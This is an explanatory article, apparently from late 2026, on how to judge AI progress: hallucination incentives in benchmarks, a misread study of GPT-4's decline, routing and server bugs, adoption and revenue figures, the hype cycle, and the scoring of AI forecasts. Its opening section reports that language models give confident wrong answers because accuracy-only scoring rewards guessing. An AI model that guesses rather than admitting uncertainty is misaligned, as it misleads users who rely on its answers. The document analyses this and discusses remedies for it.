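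An assistant could still decline to answer instead of making up a birthday. The second half of the argument is that companies train and choose models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave some.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others.

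| Scoring rule | Guesses when unsure | Declines when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| One point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one | 70 | 60 |
| The same, but minus one for a wrong answer | 40 | 60 |
| The same, but minus three for a wrong answer | −20 | 60 |

Models are usually graded on accuracy alone, which favors guessing over declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from the SimpleQA benchmark. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and hardly ever declined. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the rest. The older model's accuracy is slightly higher, though it made nearly three times as many errors.

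As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues proposed penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and a model has a chance p of being right, the model's expected gain from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). This is positive only if p is greater than t. With a penalty of three points, for example, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

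It is a little convenient for OpenAI researchers to blame benchmarks for models' guessing, because a company can train its models to a stricter rule than the public leaderboards use, and GPT-5-thinking-mini suggests that OpenAI had begun to. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid "I don't know", since people may prefer an assistant that always answers. The researchers still seem right that scoring rewards guessing, but fixing the benchmarks may not be enough.

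### What has changed since 2025

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues updated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in April 2026. They tested a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. Every model made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a company that judged the method by accuracy would have rejected it.

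Some test makers now penalize errors. Artificial Analysis does so in its net score, and its version of a legal benchmark from the software company Harvey gives no credit for any piece of work with a material hallucination.

Training methods have improved too, at least on a small scale. *KARL* (2026) rewarded two small open models for recognizing the limits of their knowledge. On one set of questions, the hallucination rate fell by 39% in one model and 20% in the other, and accuracy rose slightly in both. Earlier methods had usually made models decline to answer too often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

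Even strong models still have trouble saying that they can't answer a question. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on small artificial worlds where the right answer is always known, but one part of it includes questions whose answers the model has no way to work out. GPT-5.5 and o3, which did best on these questions, still gave a definite answer to about a quarter of them.

### The study that seemed to prove decline

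Users began complaining that ChatGPT was getting worse soon after its release. In July 2023, a paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, seemed to give these complaints scientific support. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on several tasks. In the most famous result, GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

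Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that every number in this test was prime. When they tried numbers that weren't, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". The model had swapped one habit for another, and the test rewarded only the first. A program that does no mathematics can get almost any score, depending on the questions:

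| Numbers in the test | Always answers "prime" | Always answers "not prime" |
|---|---|---|
| All prime | 100% | 0% |
| Half prime | 50% | 50% |
| Random five-digit numbers | 9% | 91% |

Chen and colleagues later repeated the test with equal numbers of each kind. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, a much smaller drop but not a trivial one. They traced part of the drop to the June version's tendency to ignore the instruction to think step by step. So the March version was apparently better at this task, with this prompt, than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in their reply.

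The evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming was weaker. In the original test, the share of its programs that ran without changes dropped from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which make it easier to read in a chat window but stop a computer from running it directly. With those marks removed, the June version passed 70% of the time.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability, which is what it can do with the right prompt, from its behavior, which is what it does with a given prompt. Further training can easily change behavior while leaving capability much the same. The change can be a real loss for users whose carefully worded prompts stop working, but it isn't evidence that the model has become less capable.

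### How a product gets worse without a weaker model

Sometimes users get a different model without choosing it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began using a router, software that sends easy requests to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. Part of the router broke on the first day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result.

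Even a router that works properly can lower quality if the company adjusts it to save money. Suppose the strong model gets 90% of requests right and the cheap one gets 75% right. If the router sends 40% of requests to the cheap model, users get correct answers 84% of the time. If it sends 80%, that rate falls to 78%, even though neither model has changed.

OpenAI also removed older models when it launched GPT-5, including GPT-4o, and many people missed GPT-4o's warmer style. Within days, the company restored it for paying customers, raised some message limits and promised to make GPT-5 friendlier. People who had lost a model they liked were right that the product had got worse for them, whatever GPT-5 scored on benchmarks. Tighter limits can also make answers worse, since some plans switch users to a smaller model when they reach the limit.

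Server faults are harder to spot. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, attributed the poor answers some users had been getting from Claude since August to three bugs. One sent requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but after a routine change to how the company spread its traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The other two interfered with the choice of the next word, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

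The misrouting also tended to affect the same people repeatedly, because later requests often went to the same server. Some users therefore got many bad answers, while others noticed nothing and presumably doubted the complaints. Anthropic's own tests had missed the problem. The company said it never reduces quality because of heavy demand. Outsiders can't check that, but the bugs are enough to explain the complaints it investigated.

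### What complaints can and can't show

In August 2026, users again complained that AI assistants were getting worse. These reports are self-selected, because annoyed users post about it while those whose assistant works as usual don't. We therefore can't use them to estimate what share of users had a problem, or whether that share was rising.

Chance alone would produce many complaints that answers are getting worse. If an assistant consistently fails on 10% of requests, someone who makes 20 requests a week will see two failures in an average week, but five or more in about one week in 23. In any given week, about 43,000 out of a million such users would see that many failures, and many of them would reasonably conclude that something had broken. Full Fact found that the same question got different answers on different days, which makes this mistake easy to make.

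The complaints deserve attention, because those of August 2025 turned out to have a real cause. Complaints are most convincing when users agree on a starting date and a specific fault, such as Chinese characters in English text. A general feeling that the assistant has become stupid is much weaker evidence.

### How satisfaction can fall while quality rises

In 1980 the marketing researcher Richard Oliver proposed that customers are pleased when a product does better than they expected and disappointed when it does worse, an idea now called expectation-confirmation theory. Anol Bhattacherjee applied the theory to software in 2001 with a survey of 122 online banking customers. Customers were more satisfied if the service had met their expectations, and satisfaction was the best predictor of whether they intended to keep using it.

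For an AI assistant, expectations can easily rise faster than quality. The numbers here are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Quality | Expected quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| Second year | 72 | 70 | +2 |
| Third year | 80 | 88 | −8 |

This user went from delighted to disappointed even though the assistant improved every year. Early users may be especially prone to this. They expected little in 2022, when a passable poem from a chatbot was astonishing, and have since read four years of announcements about how good the next model would be.

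People also change what they ask for. Suppose an assistant's success rate rises from 90% to 95% on easy jobs and from 40% to 50% on hard ones. A user who used to give it one hard job in five would have seen it succeed 80% of the time. If he is now so impressed that he gives it seven hard jobs in ten, it will succeed 63.5% of the time. He gets more out of the assistant than before, but he also sees almost twice as many failures.

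There is less direct evidence than one might expect that satisfaction with AI assistants falls as their quality rises. Ashfaq, Yun and colleagues surveyed 370 chatbot users for *I, Chatbot* (2020) and found that satisfied users were more likely to want to keep using chatbots. But those chatbots were older and simpler, and a one-time survey can't show such a decline. That would require asking the same people about their expectations and satisfaction over several years while testing the assistant separately.

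The theory can also explain why some users are satisfied with inaccurate answers, because people can only be disappointed by errors they notice. According to the EBU, just over a third of UK adults say they completely trust AI to summarize information accurately. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. Someone who never checks may be happy with an assistant that is often wrong, then feel that it has suddenly got worse when they first catch a mistake.

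### How to check for yourself

The best way to find out whether an assistant has changed is to save some prompts and answers now, then run the prompts again later. Once a company has retired a model, nobody outside the company can test it. About 30 prompts from one's own work or daily life are enough for a rough check. They should vary in difficulty. As the prime-number episode shows, any yes-or-no questions should include some where the right answer is yes and some where it is no. A few questions that nobody could answer will show whether the assistant responds that they can't be answered.

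Using a new chat with memory turned off for each prompt keeps earlier conversations from affecting the result. It also helps to record the date, the plan, the model's name if the product shows it, and whether web search was on. Running every prompt three to five times shows roughly how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. If the assistant gets a question right in three runs out of five today, a single wrong answer next month is weak evidence that it has got worse.

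Users can compare an assistant's answers over time by running the same prompts again later and pairing a random old answer with a random new one for each prompt. A friend can remove the dates and formatting and shuffle each pair so that the judge doesn't know which answer is which. It helps to mark correctness separately from style, since a user may just dislike the new tone. For questions about current events, the judge needs to check each answer against the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

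If the two versions were equally good, each would win about 15 of the 30 comparisons. A result of 18 to 12 could easily be luck. A result of 21 to 9 probably reflects a real difference, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. Even then, the result is evidence of a change only on the prompts tested. Running them again a few days later can help distinguish a temporary fault from a lasting change.

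## What do adoption figures show, and what can they not show?

Adoption figures show that AI assistants have spread very fast, but they are poor evidence of how quickly the assistants are improving. ChatGPT gained users fairly slowly in the first half of 2026, then about 200 million in two months, then few or none, while the best models kept improving throughout.

### What Americans told Pew

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% use one every day (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The share who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026.

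The last step in each series is less certain, because Pew changed the question. Until 2025 it asked people whether they had "ever used" ChatGPT, and only if they had heard at least a little about it. In 2026 it asked whether they ever use it, along with other chatbots. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and stopped would have said yes to the old question and probably no to the new one, so the new wording may understate the growth. But the list of brands may also raise the figure by reminding people of a chatbot they had forgotten. The rise from 18% to 34% came entirely under the old wording, so the upward direction is not in doubt.

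Most users think chatbots help them get things done. Gottfried and colleagues give the answers as shares of all adults, and dividing by the 49% who use chatbots gives these approximate shares of users:

| Effect on the user's own | Helps | Hurts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 61% | 10% | 29% |
| Knowledge (how informed they are) | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Creativity | 43% | 22% | 35% |
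| Happiness | 16% | 10% | 73% |

These are opinions, and they can be wrong. The programmers in METR's study, for example, thought AI had made them faster when it hadn't. The table also leaves out people who found chatbots useless and stopped using them.

In the same survey, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. They were judging whether the pace is good for people, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly can still find their own chatbot disappointing. Chatbot use doesn't show approval of AI either. Adults under 30 use chatbots more than older people do, but they are also more likely to expect AI to harm society.

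A separate survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, ten percentage points more than a year earlier. That figure is higher than Pew's later one largely because the survey excluded older people, about three-quarters of whom never use chatbots.

### Counting ChatGPT's users

Worldwide figures come mostly from the companies. OpenAI reported more than 400 million weekly users in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and more than 1 billion in July 2026 (AFP, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that the company had aimed to reach a billion by the end of 2025, so growth was slower than even OpenAI had expected. The figure was over 1.2 billion by 29 September (IT之家, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*,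 2026), and OpenAI still reported 1.2 billion in December.

| Date | Weekly users | Average gain per month since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | over 400 million | |
| End of July 2025 | over 700 million | about 60 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million | about 30 million |
| End of July 2026 | over 1 billion | about 20 million |
| End of September 2026 | over 1.2 billion | about 100 million |
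| Early December 2026 | over 1.2 billion | too small to see |

The monthly gains in users are approximate because OpenAI rounds its figures. Even so, they don't resemble any measure of capability. METR's time horizon, for example, kept doubling at a fairly steady pace, while the monthly gain fell by two-thirds and then rose fivefold.

A weekly user isn't necessarily one person. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers. OpenAI counted logged-in users by account and logged-out users by cookie, a small file a website leaves in a browser. Someone with work and personal accounts who also uses ChatGPT on a phone without logging in would count as three users. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how common this is. If the share of duplicates stays constant, growth rates are still accurate,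 but a company that starts counting logged-out visitors can add millions of users to its count at once. It isn't clear when OpenAI started including them in its public figures.

### How adoption can grow without better answers

In spring 2025, ChatGPT got an image generator that could imitate the style of the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki. The pictures went viral, and Sam Altman suggested in April that the number of users had doubled in a few weeks. If he meant a doubling from February's 400 million, it can't have lasted, because OpenAI reported just over 700 million users in late July. The feature evidently drew in a lot of people, but it didn't make ChatGPT's answers about tax or medicine more accurate. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* names multimedia as the fastest-growing use again in the second quarter of 2026.

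Price also strongly affects adoption. Bick and colleagues compared generative AI with earlier technologies three years after the first mass-market product. At that stage, about 20% of people used personal computers, about 30% used the internet, and 54.6% used generative AI. But the original IBM PC cost at least $1,565 in 1981, while ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already had. The difference in adoption therefore reflects the low price of trying an assistant at least as much as the assistant's quality.

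Companies can also put AI in front of people who never asked for it. Sixty percent of US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than use any chatbot. Microsoft has built Copilot into Windows, and Meta has put its assistant into WhatsApp. Some people will try these assistants because they are there, and keep using them out of habit. Google's share of American searchers was still very high in 2012, even though its satisfaction scores had stopped rising.

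Growth eventually slows because a market runs out of willing newcomers, which also has nothing to do with quality. Pew asked people who don't use chatbots whether they would start in the next 12 months. Gottfried and colleagues found that only 5% thought it highly likely and another 16% somewhat likely. About seven in ten thought it unlikely, including 40% who said they were not at all likely to start.

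Non-users are 51% of adults. If only the keenest 5% of them start and nobody stops, use will reach about 52% in February 2027. If the "somewhat likely" group starts too, it will reach about 60%. The share of adults using ChatGPT rose by 10 or 11 points in each of the last two years, but a smaller gain in Pew's next survey would still be compatible with rapid improvement. A result well above 60% would be more interesting, because it would mean that people who had ruled chatbots out had changed their minds.

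It may be difficult to win over non-users by improving AI assistants. Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using them. Concerns about privacy and accuracy came next, and only accuracy has to do with the quality of the answers.

### Repeat use

The behavior of people who already have an assistant is better evidence, because they know roughly what it can do. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people on individual plans use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of task, the longer they have had it. *How People Use ChatGPT* shows that messages per active user had risen among both early and late joiners. The researchers attributed the rise to better models and to users gradually discovering new uses for abilities the models already had.

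Average use per active user can rise even if nobody uses the product more. Suppose 100 people sign up, and 50 send 4 messages a week while the other 50 send 16. The average is 10. If a year later the light users have all left and the others still send 16, the average for active users has risen 60%, to 16, although the weekly total has fallen from 1,000 messages to 800. A company can avoid this problem by dividing the total by everyone who signed up, including those who left.

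Comparing only newcomers could also separate the effect of better models from the effect of practice. People who joined ChatGPT in January 2026 had no more experience with it in their first six months than January 2025 joiners had at the same stage. If a larger share of the later group were still using it after six months, the product had probably improved for beginners. If anything, the comparison would slightly understate the improvement, because the keenest people tend to join first.

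Bick and colleagues avoid the problem of quitters by measuring all workers, whether or not they use AI. The share of American working hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025. This increase of about two-fifths in nine months was much faster than the growth in the number of users, so people who already used AI at work were probably using it for longer. They may have been finding it more useful, or their employers may have told them to use it.

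### Payment and harder tasks

Paying for an assistant is stronger evidence that people value it. In early December 2026, OpenAI said that more than 100 million of ChatGPT's users were paying. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) points out that this figure includes businesses, while the February figure of 50 million covered only consumer plans. Some reports compared the two and called the increase a doubling. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* gives another 9 million paying business users for February. If the two counts are otherwise comparable, the number of paying users rose from about 59 million to 100 million, a factor of 1.7, and their share of weekly users rose from 6.6% to 8.3%.

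ChatGPT's weekly users rose by only a third over those months, so this is a good sign for the product. But it is still a count of people, in which someone on the low-cost Go plan presumably counts the same as someone on the most expensive one. A company can also gain subscribers by making the free plan worse.

Far fewer people give assistants harder work. In September, more than 35 million people a week used ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for office and programming jobs, equivalent to about 3% of the 1.2 billion who used ChatGPT. Most of the improvement METR has measured is in long programming tasks, so most ChatGPT users may have seen very little of it. According to MFour's *OpenAI Signals*, practical guidance, information-seeking and help with writing made up about three-quarters of consumer use in OpenAI's 2025 study.

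OpenAI also classifies a message as "asking" if the user wants information and "doing" if the user wants ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task. In the 2025 study, about half of messages were asking and 40% were doing, and asking was growing faster. A shift towards doing would suggest that people trusted assistants with more of the work. But these figures may understate such a shift if people take their bigger jobs to Codex.

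Revenue reflects both price and volume, and it ranks the companies differently than the number of users does. In a Pew survey, 6% of US adults said they used Claude and 44% said they used ChatGPT. Yet *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026. A program that sends Claude thousands of requests brings in more money than thousands of people who ask ChatGPT for a recipe, and a business that pays for those requests has good reason to check the results.

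OpenAI no longer treats its number of users as its most important measure. In a December memo, its president, Greg Brockman, told staff to aim directly for revenue and called weekly users a "proxy metric". 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of the memo, adds that OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, about 20% below the company's target for the quarter. The shortfall is evidence that OpenAI's sales forecasts were too optimistic rather than that AI improved more slowly. Customers may have preferred Anthropic or waited for prices to fall.

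### How many businesses use AI, and what they get

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American firms whether they use it. Using these survey data, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues reported in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024) that the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. By August 2025, the share was nearly 10%.

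Late in 2025 the Bureau also reworded its question, asking about AI used in any business function rather than only in producing goods or services. The reported adoption rate jumped to about 17%. A plumber who uses ChatGPT only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Plotting the two series as a single line would show a sudden rise in AI use, but most of that rise came from the new wording.

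*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, gives a far higher figure. They surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and about 70% said their firms used AI. Part of the difference comes from firm size, since the Census Bureau's main figure gives a café with four employees the same weight as a bank with 40,000.

Adoption figures don't show whether firms gain from using AI. More than 80% of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported that AI had no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three years, which is a modest gain but well above what most of their firms had experienced.

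Other surveys seem to contradict this one. Three-quarters of the 801 executives in a Wharton School survey reported positive returns on their AI investments, according to 凤凰网's *华尔街日报：ChatGPT发布1200天，AI距离真正变革还有多远？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal review published in June. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), from a project at MIT, became famous for the opposite finding, that 95% of organizations were getting no return. The MIT figure rests on a small number of interviews and survey answers, and on a strict definition of success, so it deserves much less weight than its fame suggests.

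The Wharton result and the one from Yotzov and colleagues can both be true. If a firm has 1,000 employees who each cost it $100,000 a year, subscriptions at $30 a month per person cost it $360,000 a year. If the subscriptions save everyone 1% of their time, the firm gains time worth $1 million, nearly three times what it paid. An executive there could truthfully report both an excellent return and no noticeable effect on productivity.

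Even when AI assistants save time, the savings may not produce measurable economic effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the linked data showed no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. These records end in 2024, before coding agents became common. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal still found no clear rise in productivity across the economy.

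### Why organizations are slow

The Journal's review concluded that AI is heading roughly where its supporters expect but will probably take as long to get there as skeptics say. It listed obstacles that a better model would do little to remove, such as messy data, long budget cycles, and employees who suspect they are training their replacements.

Its example is an insurance company that handles claims for minor car accidents. The company typically uses AI to speed up the paperwork but keeps every layer of review and approval. Suppose a claim takes 12 days, two for paperwork and ten for approvals. An assistant that halves the paperwork time cuts the total to 11 days, and one that does the paperwork instantly cuts it to 10. The large gain comes when the company lets AI estimate the damage from the customer's photographs, approve the claim and pay almost at once. So a company could use better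 and better models for years and gain little, then gain a lot in the year it redesigns the process.

The history of older technologies supports this explanation. Electricity took about 40 years to make a clear difference to productivity figures, according to the Journal, and the internet took 10 to 15 years to spread to the main parts of the economy. James Landay, who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, expects major change in organizations to take five to ten years rather than two or three.

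Altman gave a similar explanation in August 2026, as TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* reports. He admitted to the podcaster David Senra that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines" because the economy has so much inertia. People keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. He thought this was mostly good, since it would make the transition slower and smoother.

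He was talking about how fast the economy changes, so his remark isn't an admission that models have improved more slowly than he expected. Inertia is also a convenient explanation for a company that sells AI, because it blames customers for the delay. In the Journal's review, Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, gives an explanation less favorable to such companies. He thinks people in most occupations, from chief executives to construction workers, are still more skilled than current AI, and that it will affect only a small share of work.

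Slow adoption has a lot to do with the quality of AI in Acemoglu's view, but little in Altman's. The Journal found the most progress in software development, which fits both views because models are particularly good at programming and software companies change their working methods more readily than insurers do. A better test would look at people who have no organization to hold them back, such as freelance translators or self-employed accountants. If they also use AI only for small chores, organizational inertia is a poor explanation for slow adoption.

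### The hype cycle

People often describe the public mood about AI with the hype cycle, a chart that the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995. It shows expectations of a technology over time, in five phases. Jenson (2025), in *Hype is a Business Tool*, a designer's essay, describes them as follows:

| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Innovation trigger | A breakthrough appears |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Early successes get a lot of publicity, along with many failures |
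| Trough of disillusionment | Experiments disappoint and interest fades |
| Slope of enlightenment | People work out what the technology is good for |
| Plateau of productivity | It becomes a normal part of life |

Jenson's examples show that the trough can end in very different ways. Free online university courses attracted a lot of investment from about 2011 and were supposed to transform higher education, but few students finished them, and the companies turned to training certificates. The mobile internet disappointed people around 2000, when it meant reading a two-line screen. It recovered after 2007 and exceeded the original hype, an outcome Jenson considers the exception. He thinks the early peak keeps recurring because companies exaggerate to raise money before it runs out.

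Gartner's hype cycle placed generative AI at the peak of inflated expectations in 2023 and in the trough of disillusionment by 2025. In January 2026, Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock expected AI to stay there all year. Gartner still forecast that worldwide spending on AI would grow by 44% in 2026, to about $2.5 trillion, which suggests that disillusioned customers can keep buying.

Checks of the record don't support Jenson's claim that nearly every innovation has gone through this cycle. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), by the venture investor Michael Mullany, counts more than 200 technologies in Gartner's yearly charts. Over 50 of them appeared in only one year, and only a handful moved along the curve even roughly as it predicts. In 2024, *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through excitement and disappointment to wide adoption,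 and that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough never recover.

Some of the technologies that vanished from the charts may have done well, since Gartner also drops entries that no longer count as emerging. But the cycle clearly isn't a law, and it seems like one mainly because people remember the mobile phone and forget the failures. Knowing that AI assistants are in the trough is little help in deciding whether to bet on them, because the mobile internet and the online courses were both once there too.

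A more basic limitation is that the chart's vertical axis shows expectations, which can fall while the technology improves. Phones gained faster processors and better screens throughout the years when people were disappointed in them. Generative AI was in Gartner's trough in 2025 and 2026, while the time horizons METR measured kept growing rapidly.

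## How have dated forecasts of AI progress turned out?

People who follow AI closely have predicted test scores a year ahead fairly well, but they have greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Events have mostly moved more slowly than in the best-known scenario of very fast progress. Predictions that models were about to stop improving have been wrong so far.

Dated forecasts are the fairest test of expectations because nobody can adjust them after seeing the result.

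### How to score a forecast

The simplest way to judge forecasts is to count how many came true. *State of AI Report*, an investor's annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, 33 (48%) were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. That hit rate is hard to judge because it depends on how bold the predictions were. As *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, anyone can get 100% by predicting sunrises, so the useful comparison is between forecasters who answered the same questions.

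For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a survey that asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be.

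| Would OpenAI raise its risk rating in 2025? | Median forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 30% | Yes | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| Models acting on their own | 65% | Yes | (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12 |

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than the score for saying 50% every time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. Forecasters can also expect their best score when they state what they actually believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 by saying 100%.

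A forecast given as a range needs a different test. If a forecaster gives many 80% ranges, about 80% of them should contain the true value. But anyone can achieve that with very wide ranges, so a good scoring rule also penalizes width. One common rule, the interval score, adds the width of the range to a penalty for each unit by which the result misses it. For a 60% range, the penalty for missing is five points per unit, so a range of 15 to 40 hours gets 25 penalty points if the result falls inside it and 75 if the result is 50 hours.

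### Ajeya Cotra's 24 hours

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came third of 421 people in that survey. On 14 January 2026 she predicted what the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 by December. Growth had lately looked faster, so Cotra raised her median to 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance of a result below 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above 40.

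Seven weeks later she called her software forecasts "much too conservative". METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66. She didn't take the number literally, but METR's collection had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

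Kinniment and colleagues reported a figure of 27 hours in November. Cotra's January median was off from that by three hours, and her March guess was almost four times too high. Her January forecast seems to have been right, though a model released in the last weeks of December could still change this.

METR had to change the tasks in between, which complicates the comparison. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. If Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February and horizons then doubled every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, the leading model would have reached about 46 hours by September or 68 by November, both above Cotra's range. So either the 12-hour estimate was too high, which its wide error range allows, or the new tasks give the same model a shorter horizon than the old ones did. If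 the new tasks do give shorter horizons, her March complaint about her own forecast may have been justified.

The uncertainty that ErnestScribbler found in the human timings would allow anything from 12 to 62 hours, a range that extends from below Cotra's 20th percentile to above her 80th.

Her January forecast should be scored as correct as worded, because it was about the horizon METR would report. It is still unclear whether she judged the pace of progress correctly. The question would have been better if it had specified the set of tasks, or included a rule for what should happen if METR replaced that set.

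### The surveys for 2025 and 2026

The survey in which Cotra did so well ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes it as a way to track AI progress in what might be a pivotal year. Most respondents came through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, so they were not a representative sample of the public.

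| | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
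| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

The forecasters did well on the five benchmarks. Their forecasts were almost exactly right on two, too low on two and too high on one. On average, 81% of their 80% confidence ranges contained the result, very close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts, although fewer than four in ten respondents gave a range.

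Respondents' largest benchmark error was on Cybench, partly because many wrongly expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of attracting scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected scores to climb quickly to about 90%, where they thought the benchmark would saturate.

The revenue forecasts were much further off. The survey's starting figure was out of date because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. This explains only part of the error, since respondents typically expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold from the correct figure. They underestimated how much customers would pay for AI even though they expected it to transform the world within a few years. They overestimated the rise in public concern, which they expected to grow about fivefold but which barely changed.

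A survey of forecasts for 2026 closed on 25 January, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, and can't be scored until the year ends. A few other forecasts give an early indication. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The panel had expected roughly that much progress to take about eight months.

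By June, traders on Manifold's prediction market *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a 96% chance that METR's horizon would exceed 20 hours. They were right, but half the year's models were already out, so their forecast deserves less credit than the same forecast made in January.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project released in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming at the leading company early in 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. One of its authors thought events would probably move more slowly. In a reply to *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a skeptic's list of forecasts, he called the story roughly his 80th percentile for speed.

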